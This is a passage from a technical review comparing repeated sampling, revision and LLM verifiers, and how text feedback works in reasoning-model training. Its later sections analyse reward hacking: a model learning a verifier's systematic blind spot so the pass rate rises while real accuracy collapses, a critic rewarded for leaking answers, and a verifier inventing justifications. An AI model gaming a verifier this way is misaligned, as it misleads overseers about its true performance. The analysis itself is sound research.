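That 61% equals the underlying model's pass@16. Sixteen answers of 60,000 to 65,000 tokens come to about a million, so with a perfect verifier the same accuracy would take roughly an eighth of the 7.6 million tokens. In a test of eight parallel answers from an earlier version of the model, choosing a program with one verifier verdict on each gave 43% accuracy, and eight verdicts on each gave 48%. At least one program was right for 54% of problems, so even with eight verdicts the verifier still missed a right program on about 6% of them.

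Parallel threads can also share results. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary and uses the summary to write the next drafts. One configuration has eight drafts, then four, then one. The summary has a maximum length, so prompts don't grow with every round. The method scored 11 points higher than a single long answer on AIME 2024 and 9 points higher on AIME 2025. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the procedure added about 5 more points. The comparison matched the number of tokens along the path to the final answer, but not the total, so the method used more compute.

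Bilal and colleagues combined sequential revision with parallel sampling. They revised four answers at a time, replaced each one with a fresh answer once a revision left it unchanged, and took a majority vote over the final versions. On MATH-500, this scored 84.6%, the same as majority voting with equal compute, while revision without replacement scored 81.5%. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, the combined method matched majority voting on two and was worse by up to 7.3 points on the other two. It collected only about a sixth as many votes as majority voting, which is a disadvantage if revision rarely corrects an answer.

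### Tokens, money and time

Comparing the two methods at equal tokens written is biased toward revision, because it leaves out the earlier tokens that the model rereads. In Sharma and Chopra's setup, six full steps of 4,096 tokens add about 61,000 tokens of earlier text to the prompts, although a provider may charge little for text the system has already processed.

Yang and colleagues include every call in their costs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of the 60 mathematics problems with one answer each, at 5.1 cents per problem. Adding a critique and revision raised this to 48 at 9.6 cents. Voting over three answers solved 50 at 14.4 cents, and having the model choose among the three solved 52 at 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 with one answer each at 10.3 cents, which was more problems for less money than either three-answer method.

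Parallel sampling is usually faster, because independent answers can be generated at the same time, while each revision has to wait for the previous one. The full ByteDance system averages about 475,000 tokens per thread. At 100 tokens per second, generating them sequentially would take nearly 80 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for a single answer. Running the eight verdicts in parallel would shorten the wait.

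Revision can be faster than parallel sampling when there is too little hardware to run every answer at once. Bilal and colleagues allowed four answers at a time, so majority voting had to generate its samples in batches. Their revision method was faster because a model can check existing text in blocks of 32 tokens but has to write new text one token at a time, so an unchanged 512-token answer takes 17 steps instead of 513. On one GPU, the median question took 78.5 seconds with their method and 176.5 with majority voting, at the same accuracy. When they allowed both methods the same number of steps, accuracy was again equal, but majority voting used less than half the compute.

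Revision can also save time by using fewer tokens overall. *CoRefine* (2026), in which a small controller guides an average of 2.7 rounds, reports a 63% speedup over a majority vote of 20 answers. The gain was much smaller on AIME 2024, where CoRefine took 10.4 hours with 90.0% accuracy and the majority vote took 11.9 hours with 90.6%. Those hours probably cover the whole benchmark, so they measure how long the hardware was busy rather than how long one user would wait for an answer.

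## How good are language models as verifiers?

The ByteDance system depended on a model judging programs without running them. Other evidence on using models as judges is mixed. On questions with known answers, a weighted combination of imperfect verifiers can find most of the right answers that majority voting misses, and a trained verifier can check competition proofs. But judges often accept the same wrong answers, so collecting more verdicts may not help. Most models also judge research proposals no better than chance.

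### When is checking easier than solving?

Checking is easy when a right answer comes with evidence that is quick to test. In Game of 24, finding an expression that equals 24 may require searching through many candidates, but checking one takes a single calculation. A bare numerical answer to a competition problem comes with no such evidence, so the verifier has to follow the reasoning or solve the problem again. If the verifier is the same model as the generator, it may well repeat the generator's mistake.

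A written proof contains all the evidence needed to judge it, but a verifier has to check every step before accepting it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to produce correct final answers often call proofs valid despite obvious flaws. This training gives them little practice at checking, since a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. When the paper's own generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors.

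They still expected models to learn the skill, because people can find flaws in a proof without seeing a correct one. Confirming a reported flaw is also easier than finding it. If one reading finds a given flaw with probability q, then at least one of n independent readings finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is the coverage formula applied to errors. With q at 10%, 64 readings find the flaw 99.9% of the time. False alarms also add up. If each reading of a correct proof has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, the proof passes all 64 readings only 27% of the time. Many readings are therefore most useful when a second check removes the false alarms.

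### Scores, steps and written verdicts

Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers, one better than the other, by minimising

log(1 + exp(s_worse − s_better))

where the two s terms are the scores. The loss is small when the better answer scores much higher. Only the difference matters, so a score of 0.8 from one reward model can mean something different from 0.8 from another, as Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*.

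Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, help to locate an error, but the system must then combine the step scores into one score for the answer. Multiplying them penalises long solutions. For example, 20 correct steps scored at 0.99 each give only 0.82.

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so it can redo a calculation or test a special case. This written critique can improve the verdict even if the generator never sees it. GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong Game of 24 answers when it reasoned first. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) made a reasoning model judge mathematical solutions without reasoning first. It wrote 27 to 40 times less text, but the precision of its error reports fell to between 39% and 56%.

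Their own verifier uses both modes. It first makes k quick checks of the whole solution and accepts the most common result if enough of them agree. Otherwise it makes k/8 slow checks, or one if k is below 8. During training, it earned a reward only for naming the exact step with the first error or for correctly reporting no error. It also received a penalty for unsuitable length.

In the full system, the generator receives the error analysis and writes one new solution, which becomes the final answer without another check. On AIME 2024, the system was more accurate than the baselines and used about a quarter as many solutions. The comparison with majority voting doesn't show whether the analysis helped or the verifier only identified when another attempt was needed.

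### A verifier trained on proofs

Shao and colleagues' verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians' score.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's scores became no more accurate.

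Reasoning before a verdict can improve the verdict, but more truthful critiques did not improve it here. They are still useful to a generator, which can only repair flaws that exist. The 0.96 rating may be too high, since the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the rating.

The researchers then trained a generator to write proofs and assess them honestly. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a rating of its self-assessment. A worthless proof presented as perfect earned nothing, while the same proof with an accurate list of its flaws earned up to 0.24. A correct proof that the generator recognised as correct earned up to 1.

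As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to label. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled proofs itself by running many analyses of each proof and having the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw held up, the proof counted as correct. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis missed a flaw, the proof would have entered the training data as correct, so this method can't remove a blind spot that all the analyses share.

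For each competition problem, the finished model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It then rewrote the best proofs, using analyses that reported flaws where possible, until one proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had passed. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

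The fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model had usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. People did the grading, so this is good evidence that the verdicts were sound, although it covers only 24 problems from three competitions. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-level problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek graded the proofs with its own verifier, which it had trained its generator to satisfy.

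### Judging several answers together

A verifier that scores each answer separately can't use agreement among answers, which is the only information majority voting uses. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a small network that uses both the content of each answer and its agreement with the others. The network estimates the probability that each answer is right from the generator's internal representations of all the answers. Some parts of the network compare all the answers, while others work only within one answer or among answers with the same result.

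With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, a verifier that sees several answers together improved best-of-64 accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6% over strong baselines. As a control, the researchers also trained the same network on single answers to measure how much seeing the other answers helps.

The network took 0.006 seconds to judge 16 answers, while a language model that read all 16 and chose one took about 130 seconds. The network is fast enough to judge intermediate answers while the generator is still writing, and to stop all attempts once one answer scores high enough. Stopping early reached the same peak accuracy as other verifiers in less than half the time. The method needs labelled training problems and access to the generator's internals, which commercial models usually don't provide.

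### Combining weak verifiers

Another approach is to have many different verifiers check the same answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, uses 33 reward models and language model judges. These differ by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they pick a right answer, so a plain average gives too much weight to the bad ones.

Weaver turns each score into an accept or reject vote and weights it by the verifier's error rates. If a verifier has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, its acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by t/f, and its rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). A strict verifier with rates of 60% and 2% raises the odds 30-fold when it accepts. A lenient one with rates of 95% and 60% raises them only 1.6-fold when it accepts, but cuts them to an eighth when it rejects.

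Normally, estimating these rates takes many labelled answers. Weaver instead works them out from how often the verifiers agree. If a share p of answers is right and verifiers err independently, then verifiers i and j both accept a share

p·tᵢtⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢfⱼ

of all answers, and verifier i alone accepts p·tᵢ + (1 − p)·fᵢ. Weaver can count both of these shares without knowing which answers are right. With 33 verifiers, there are 66 unknown rates and 561 such equations, and Weaver looks for the rates that fit them best. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate p and set the thresholds for the votes.

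The equations can have more than one solution unless most verifiers are better than chance, so Weaver first drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. In one test, dropping them raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

The main experiment drew 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
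|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The two MMLU sets are multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Majority voting falls 19.7 points short of coverage and Weaver falls 4.2 points short, so Weaver closes 79% of the gap.

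Weaver does less well with smaller models. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger, it averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for voting and 97.4% for coverage, so it closed about a third of the gap between voting and coverage. Some of that gap may come from lucky guesses. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the small generator had 95.2% coverage and the large one only 81.0%, probably because the small model's guesses were more scattered. A verifier that reads the reasoning may have good reason to reject a lucky guess.

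Part of the headline gain may come from choosing a rule for dropping verifiers that suited the benchmark, since the best rule differed between benchmarks. On MATH-500, dropping only the verifiers that rarely accept gave 93.4%, the same as the main result, while also dropping those that almost always accept gave 90.8%.

The 72.1% result on GPQA is a bigger concern. In Iyengar's analysis, the combined scores that the Weaver team released reached only about 43%, no better than a first answer. Those scores may not come from the final version of the method. Until someone explains the difference, the MATH-500 result, which Iyengar's analysis broadly supports, is more trustworthy.

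### When judges share mistakes

Weaver's formula treats the verifiers' mistakes as independent. If two verifiers, each with a t/f of 5, always agree, the odds that an answer is correct should rise 5-fold when both accept it, but the formula raises them 25-fold.

Language model judges share many mistakes. The Weaver data include verdicts from eight judges on 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers, and Iyengar found that a third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.04 between verifiers' scores, which is weak evidence that verifiers err independently. On average, the eight judges accept 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Two judges with those rates would have a correlation of about 0.23 even if their mistakes were independent, because both accept right answers more often than wrong ones.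 An average near zero suggests that many of the verifiers were poor, and it is little help in judging whether the good ones make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes limit the value of taking a majority verdict over several calls. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of k calls accepts. Iyengar proves that, on a given problem, k calls give a lower precision ceiling than one call exactly when

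F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

that is, when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and each verifier call accepts a correct answer with probability 0.9. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible, and each call accepts a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.7. The verifier always rejects the other 40%.

| Calls per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision ceiling |
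|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 42% | 68% |
| 3 | 97% | 47% | 67% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 54% | 65% |
| Very many | 100% | 60% | 62.5% |

A majority vote makes the most likely verdict on each answer more certain. Each call accepts a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.7, so with enough calls the majority always accepts it. If that probability were 0.4, the majority would eventually reject all the plausible wrong answers, and the ceiling would rise from 79% to 100%.

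The voting rule also affects the ceiling. If all nine calls must accept an answer in the original example, only 39% of right answers pass, but only 2.4% of wrong ones do, so the ceiling rises to 94%. This may be why Shao and colleagues could rely on 64 unanimous checks, and it supports the ByteDance system's rule of stopping only after eight favourable verdicts. But requiring unanimity takes more attempts, and it can't remove a wrong answer that every call accepts.

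In Iyengar's experiments, each call went to one of the eight judges at random. On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right ones by 2.6%. It lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but verified success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised verified success by 1.2 points with 4 answers per question and 4.8 points with 64.

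The judges' average error rates would have implied a gain of 10 points instead of the actual 4.8. Those averages don't reflect how the error rates vary with the difficulty of the question, so the value of extra verdicts has to be measured on the task itself.

Combining different verifiers helps more than querying the same one repeatedly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found only modest gains from varying a verifier's prompt or temperature, while combining several verifiers improved on the best single one by up to 8.5%. The gains from combining shrank as the number of verifiers grew, which the researchers attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

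### Judging research proposals

All of these tests had answer keys or expert graders, but there may be no way to tell whether a research proposal is good until someone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair was initially 53%, barely above chance, and rose to 68% for revised scores that the researcher had marked as strongly confident.

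The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one such researcher scored at least two points apart. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. The top score could be luck, since the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would be expected to score about 60%. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. These gains make luck less likely, though both tests used the same pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests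 of AI agents.

Some errors arose because models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

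A weak judge adds little to repeated sampling. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a judge ranks a good one above a bad one 60% of the time. Letting the judge choose between two proposals raises the chance of getting a good one from 50% to 55%. A judge that is right 77% of the time would raise it to 63.5%. This test also left out pairs with similar scores, so many real choices are closer than the ones it included.

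*rTaste* (2026) suggests that agents have a similar weakness when they judge their own ideas. The agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted the results and chose among the experiments. They were worse at judging their proposals than at producing them. The study also notes that opinions of a research idea can change once someone has tried it, so even perfect agreement with researchers' initial preferences wouldn't show that a model can pick the research that succeeds.

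## What does text feedback add in training, compared with a pass or fail reward?

A critique or a retry can improve one answer, but it leaves the model unchanged. Training changes the model's weights so that its first answer to a new problem is better. Most training on reasoning problems uses only pass or fail verdicts. Text feedback can provide a training signal when those verdicts give none, and in several experiments it produced better results from fewer attempts. But some of those gains disappeared on problems outside the training set, and text feedback hasn't removed the need for a reliable verifier.

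### Learning from pass or fail

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to one problem. A verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0, and the method calculates an advantage for each:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 2 of 8 answers pass, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. A wrong answer with nine good steps and one bad one counts against all ten.

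If every answer fails, each reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every answer passes. With success rate p and G answers per group, the probability of a wasted group is

(1 − p)^G + p^G

For groups of eight, that is 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%.

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, measured how often a pass or fail reward gives no training signal. They tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 programming problems, with attempts in groups of four. The model failed on 83% of its attempts, and 74% of the groups gave no signal because all four attempts had the same result. If all the problems had been equally hard, only about 47% of the groups would have given no signal. Uneven difficulty raises this share because attempts at a very hard or very easy problem tend to get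 the same result.

Sampling a bigger group of answers for each problem is a remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that reliably estimating even one component of the update takes on the order of 1/p answers, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, that is about a thousand answers.

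Text feedback can help when a model's first attempts rarely succeed. Suppose a critique raises the chance of success from 1% on the first attempt to 50% on the second. A group of eight revisions then contains at least one right answer 99.6% of the time, and training can make the model more likely to give that answer without the critique.

### Learning from revised answers

Song and colleagues study feedback that is available during training but not when the model is used. They train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, critiques each first answer in under 200 words, and Llama then revises the answer.

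In Song and colleagues' first method, self-distillation, the learner trains to give the revised answer to the original question. The weight on each revision is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Ordinary GRPO would subtract the average reward of the revisions, so if the critiques made every revision right, every weight would be zero. Under their rule, if one first answer in eight is right, each right revision gets a weight of 0.875.

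The revisions come from a prompt that includes the critique, so an exact method would also multiply each weight by the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over every token and varies widely. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving it out, although this biases the update. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) keeps a similar correction in a related method, which uses privileged information to generate attempts at problems the model almost never solves unaided.

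The second method, feedback modelling, adds to reward training by having the learner predict the critique from the question and answer. The learner can therefore learn from a failed answer even when its revision also fails.

The table shows the share of problems the learner solved with one answer and no feedback. "GRPO, two attempts" is ordinary reward training in which the learner also receives critiques and revises its answer. The two MATH-500 rows are for training on different sets of problems.

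| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

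The gains over two-attempt GRPO are very large on two of the three puzzles but only 2 to 6 points on MATH-500. On Shortest Path, which asks for a route through a grid, the model trained with one-attempt GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. A critique that includes a legal move gets the model out of this pattern, while a reward of zero only indicates again that the answer was wrong.

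Song and colleagues also showed that the content of the critiques mattered, using a control that many studies of prompting lack. When they replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500.

It's less clear what kind of content it was. The critic's prompt includes no reference answer, but the critic is nearly 30 times the learner's size and can presumably solve many of the problems itself. One printed critique for Shortest Path lists the whole route, cell by cell. Some of the gain probably comes from learning a stronger model's solutions. Training the learner directly on those solutions would have been a useful comparison, but the main results don't include it.

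Singh and colleagues also train the critic, rewarding it when the generator's revised answer passes the verifier, because a correct critique may not help the generator. On MATH-500, GRPO alone reached 36.6%, GRPO with an untrained critic 39.6%, and joint training 46.6%. The critic is still used at test time, so joint training's 10-point lead over GRPO alone includes the benefit of a second attempt. Its 7-point lead over GRPO with an untrained critic is a fairer comparison, though joint training also taught the generator to use critiques. The critic could still earn the reward by solving the problem itself and giving the generator the answer.

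### A model as its own teacher

Sampling a revision isn't strictly necessary. In SDPO, a method from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model rereads its own answer with the feedback in the prompt. Each token gets the advantage

log [ P(token | question, feedback) / P(token | question) ]

In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the code that includes n. Training then mainly changes the probability of that part instead of the whole answer.

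For programming, the feedback is the error output or, if another answer in the group passed, that answer. On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the samples. After 60 training steps, the score was 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with a passing answer alone, and 48.3% with both. When Hübotter and colleagues also put the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt, the score dropped to 44.5%, which looks like anchoring again.

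These results have a serious problem. The model trained on the same 131 problems that it was tested on, with half of each problem's tests held back. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, split the problems instead of the tests. The table shows the change in accuracy on new problems after 200 training steps:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 |
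| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO gained 17 to 18 points on the problems it had trained on, even on unseen tests, so it had learned to solve those particular problems. With both Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on these problems too after about 160 steps, but the original comparison stopped at around 80. Results on science questions were similar. Training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

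*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers the explanation that a model that can see the solution writes more confidently than it otherwise could. Their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per response without help, and 9 times when it could see the full solution. These words often mark places where the model goes back to recheck a step.

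They then trained the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% after training on the guided ones. A perfect verifier would have approved every response in both sets. The guided responses were also six times shorter, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy fell because they expressed less doubt or because they were shorter. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports an even quicker failure, with SDPO's mathematics score falling to zero within 20 steps on the base version of Qwen3-8B.

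Adhinarta and colleagues also ran a placebo test on OPSD, a similar method whose teacher reads a reference solution. They removed the solution or replaced it with one for a different problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on three competition sets before training. After training, it averaged 65.0% with the right solution, 65.3% with none and 65.1% with the wrong one, so the solution didn't produce the small gain. The gains were large when they tested the model with its long reasoning mode off, but mostly because the teacher had that mode on and the student learned to imitate it.

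The form of the feedback may still matter. Even the correct steps are worded differently in a reference solution, so the teacher penalises good steps for their phrasing. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a critic copy the student's correct steps word for word and rewrite only the faulty ones. At matched generation compute, average accuracy was 35.8% with these critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, so the gap between critiques and reference solutions is about one and a half problems, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint for each method on those same problems. The teacher also had its reasoning mode on and the student didn't, which could explain much of the lead over GRPO.

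### Before the first success

Memorising a problem is fine if the aim is only to solve that problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine contest problems, updating it after every 16 attempts. On each problem, 64 samples from the model before this training had less than a 3% chance of including a right answer. GRPO, which uses only the pass or fail reward, has nothing to learn from until an attempt passes, but SDPO can learn from the error messages.

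Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for blind resampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the accumulated feedback in the prompt. SDPO also solved one problem that neither of the other methods did, first succeeding on attempt 321. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn from text feedback before its first success. However, the comparison covers only nine problems, chosen because at least one of the methods had solved them, and counting attempts leaves out the computation needed for the updates.

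*I-SDPO* (2026) builds on the same idea. It favours self-distillation while every sampled answer fails and relies on rewards once some succeed. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 70.3% on science questions, 4.6 points above SDPO and 13.6 above GRPO. That puts GRPO at about 57%, but it averaged 67% on the same four subjects in Adhinarta and colleagues' runs, so the GRPO baseline in *I-SDPO* was probably weak or undertrained.

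### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) stores what it learns as instructions in a prompt. It runs the current prompt on a few training problems and gives a language model the transcripts, scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors or failed grading criteria. That model then writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same problems, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a validation set. Later rounds start from prompts that are the best on at least one validation problem, which keeps the search from settling on a single approach too early.

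Across six tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.2% with the original prompts, 48.9% after GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Most of GEPA's runs only scored prompts on the validation set, and between 79 and 737 runs produced text for it to learn from.

GEPA's biggest lead over GRPO, 62.3% to 43.3%, was on questions that require two rounds of document search. Its prompt for these questions included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. On AIME 2025, GRPO scored higher, 38% to 32%. This pattern would make sense if prompts mainly supply missing instructions, which someone could have written at the start, as in Aphale and Singh's robot experiments. Song and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since Feedback Descent, which like GEPA leaves the model's weights unchanged, did not improve results on Knights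 and Knaves but beat GRPO at story writing.

### Can text replace the verdict?

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, go furthest in dropping the pass or fail reward. They collect answers with comments from users or a model, then train the generator to produce each answer from a prompt that begins with its comment. At inference, the prompt begins with praise, and the model writes the kind of answer that would receive it. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat GRPO.

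It doesn't escape the problem of errors, though. If training works perfectly, the probability of an answer o to a question x under praise is proportional to

P(o | x) × P(praise | x, o)

This is exactly the distribution of praised answers, so the trained model is right as often as praised answers are. The precision ceiling from repeated sampling therefore also applies to the trained model. If the generator never produces a right answer to a problem, training on praise can't teach it one, unless the model generalises from other problems.

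The methods differ in where the text comes from and in what decides the direction of learning:

| Method | Source of the text | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Larger model | Verifier (a model judge for writing) |
| Singh and colleagues | Critic trained alongside | Verifier |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Evaluation output | Score on the task |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Error output, passing answers | The model's own reading of the text |
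| Kara and Ersoy | Larger model with the solution | The model's own reading of the text |
| Luo and colleagues | Users or a model | The text itself |

The methods in the first three rows use text to choose what to try and a score to decide whether to keep it. The clearest failures on new problems come from SDPO, which also uses the text to set the direction of the update. The studies use different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if rich feedback helps generate candidates but is a poor way to verify them.

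### What errors do to training

If a verifier has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, a right answer receives an average reward of t and a wrong one receives f. The difference, t − f, is Youden's index, J, and it pushes the model towards right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that verifier errors mostly slow training down if J is above zero, but that training stagnates or makes the model worse if J is zero or negative. For the same J, false positives often did more harm than false negatives.

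The best verifier for selecting answers may therefore not be the best one for training. A strict threshold can have a higher precision ceiling than a lenient one but a lower J, which weakens the training signal.

The rule about J is reassuring only while the verifier's error rates stay fixed, and training can change them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines systematic verifier errors, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain keyword. If the pattern that triggers the error is easy to learn and conflicts with the real task, the model can unlearn the right behaviour and collapse. Gupta and Joshi found that this can happen even when the initial error rate is low.

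In a simplified example, the model trains each round to reproduce the answers the verifier accepted, so each kind of answer grows in proportion to its acceptance rate. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but it always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer, which starts at 0.1% of all answers.

| Rounds | Right | Always-accepted wrong | Share the verifier accepts |
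|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 1 | 66% | 0.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 98% | 1.7% | 90% |
| 20 | 92% | 7.6% | 91% |
| 50 | 34% | 66% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

J falls from 0.85 at the start to about −0.1 by round 5. By then the ordinary mistakes are gone, and nearly every remaining wrong answer is one the verifier always accepts. The measured pass rate keeps rising while the model gets worse. Measuring J only at the start would miss this, so it needs to be measured again on the model's current answers, using a more accurate check than the training verifier.

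There is much less evidence about wrong critiques. Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback may leave SDPO with nothing to learn. SDPO also did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, probably because small models make poor use of feedback. The damage from wrong critiques should also depend on the method. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, a critique that leads to a wrong revision does limited harm, because the verifier gives that revision no reward. Their feedback modelling lacks this protection because it trains the model to predict every critique, including wrong ones.

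## How should a fixed amount of compute be divided?

A fixed amount of compute can go toward another answer from the same model, another check of an existing answer, an answer from a second model, or a revision. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared well-known methods across eight open models and more than 30 billion generated tokens, and found that no method was best throughout. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best choice depends on the generator, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. The practical questions are how to find the right division for a given task and how much compute the search takes.

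### The price of a checked answer

Many comparisons between checking and voting give both methods the same number of solutions and ignore what the checks cost. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included that cost. In their setup, the same model solves the problem and judges the solutions, and it reasons in writing before each verdict. If it writes S solutions with V verdicts on each, and a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

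C = S(1 + λV)

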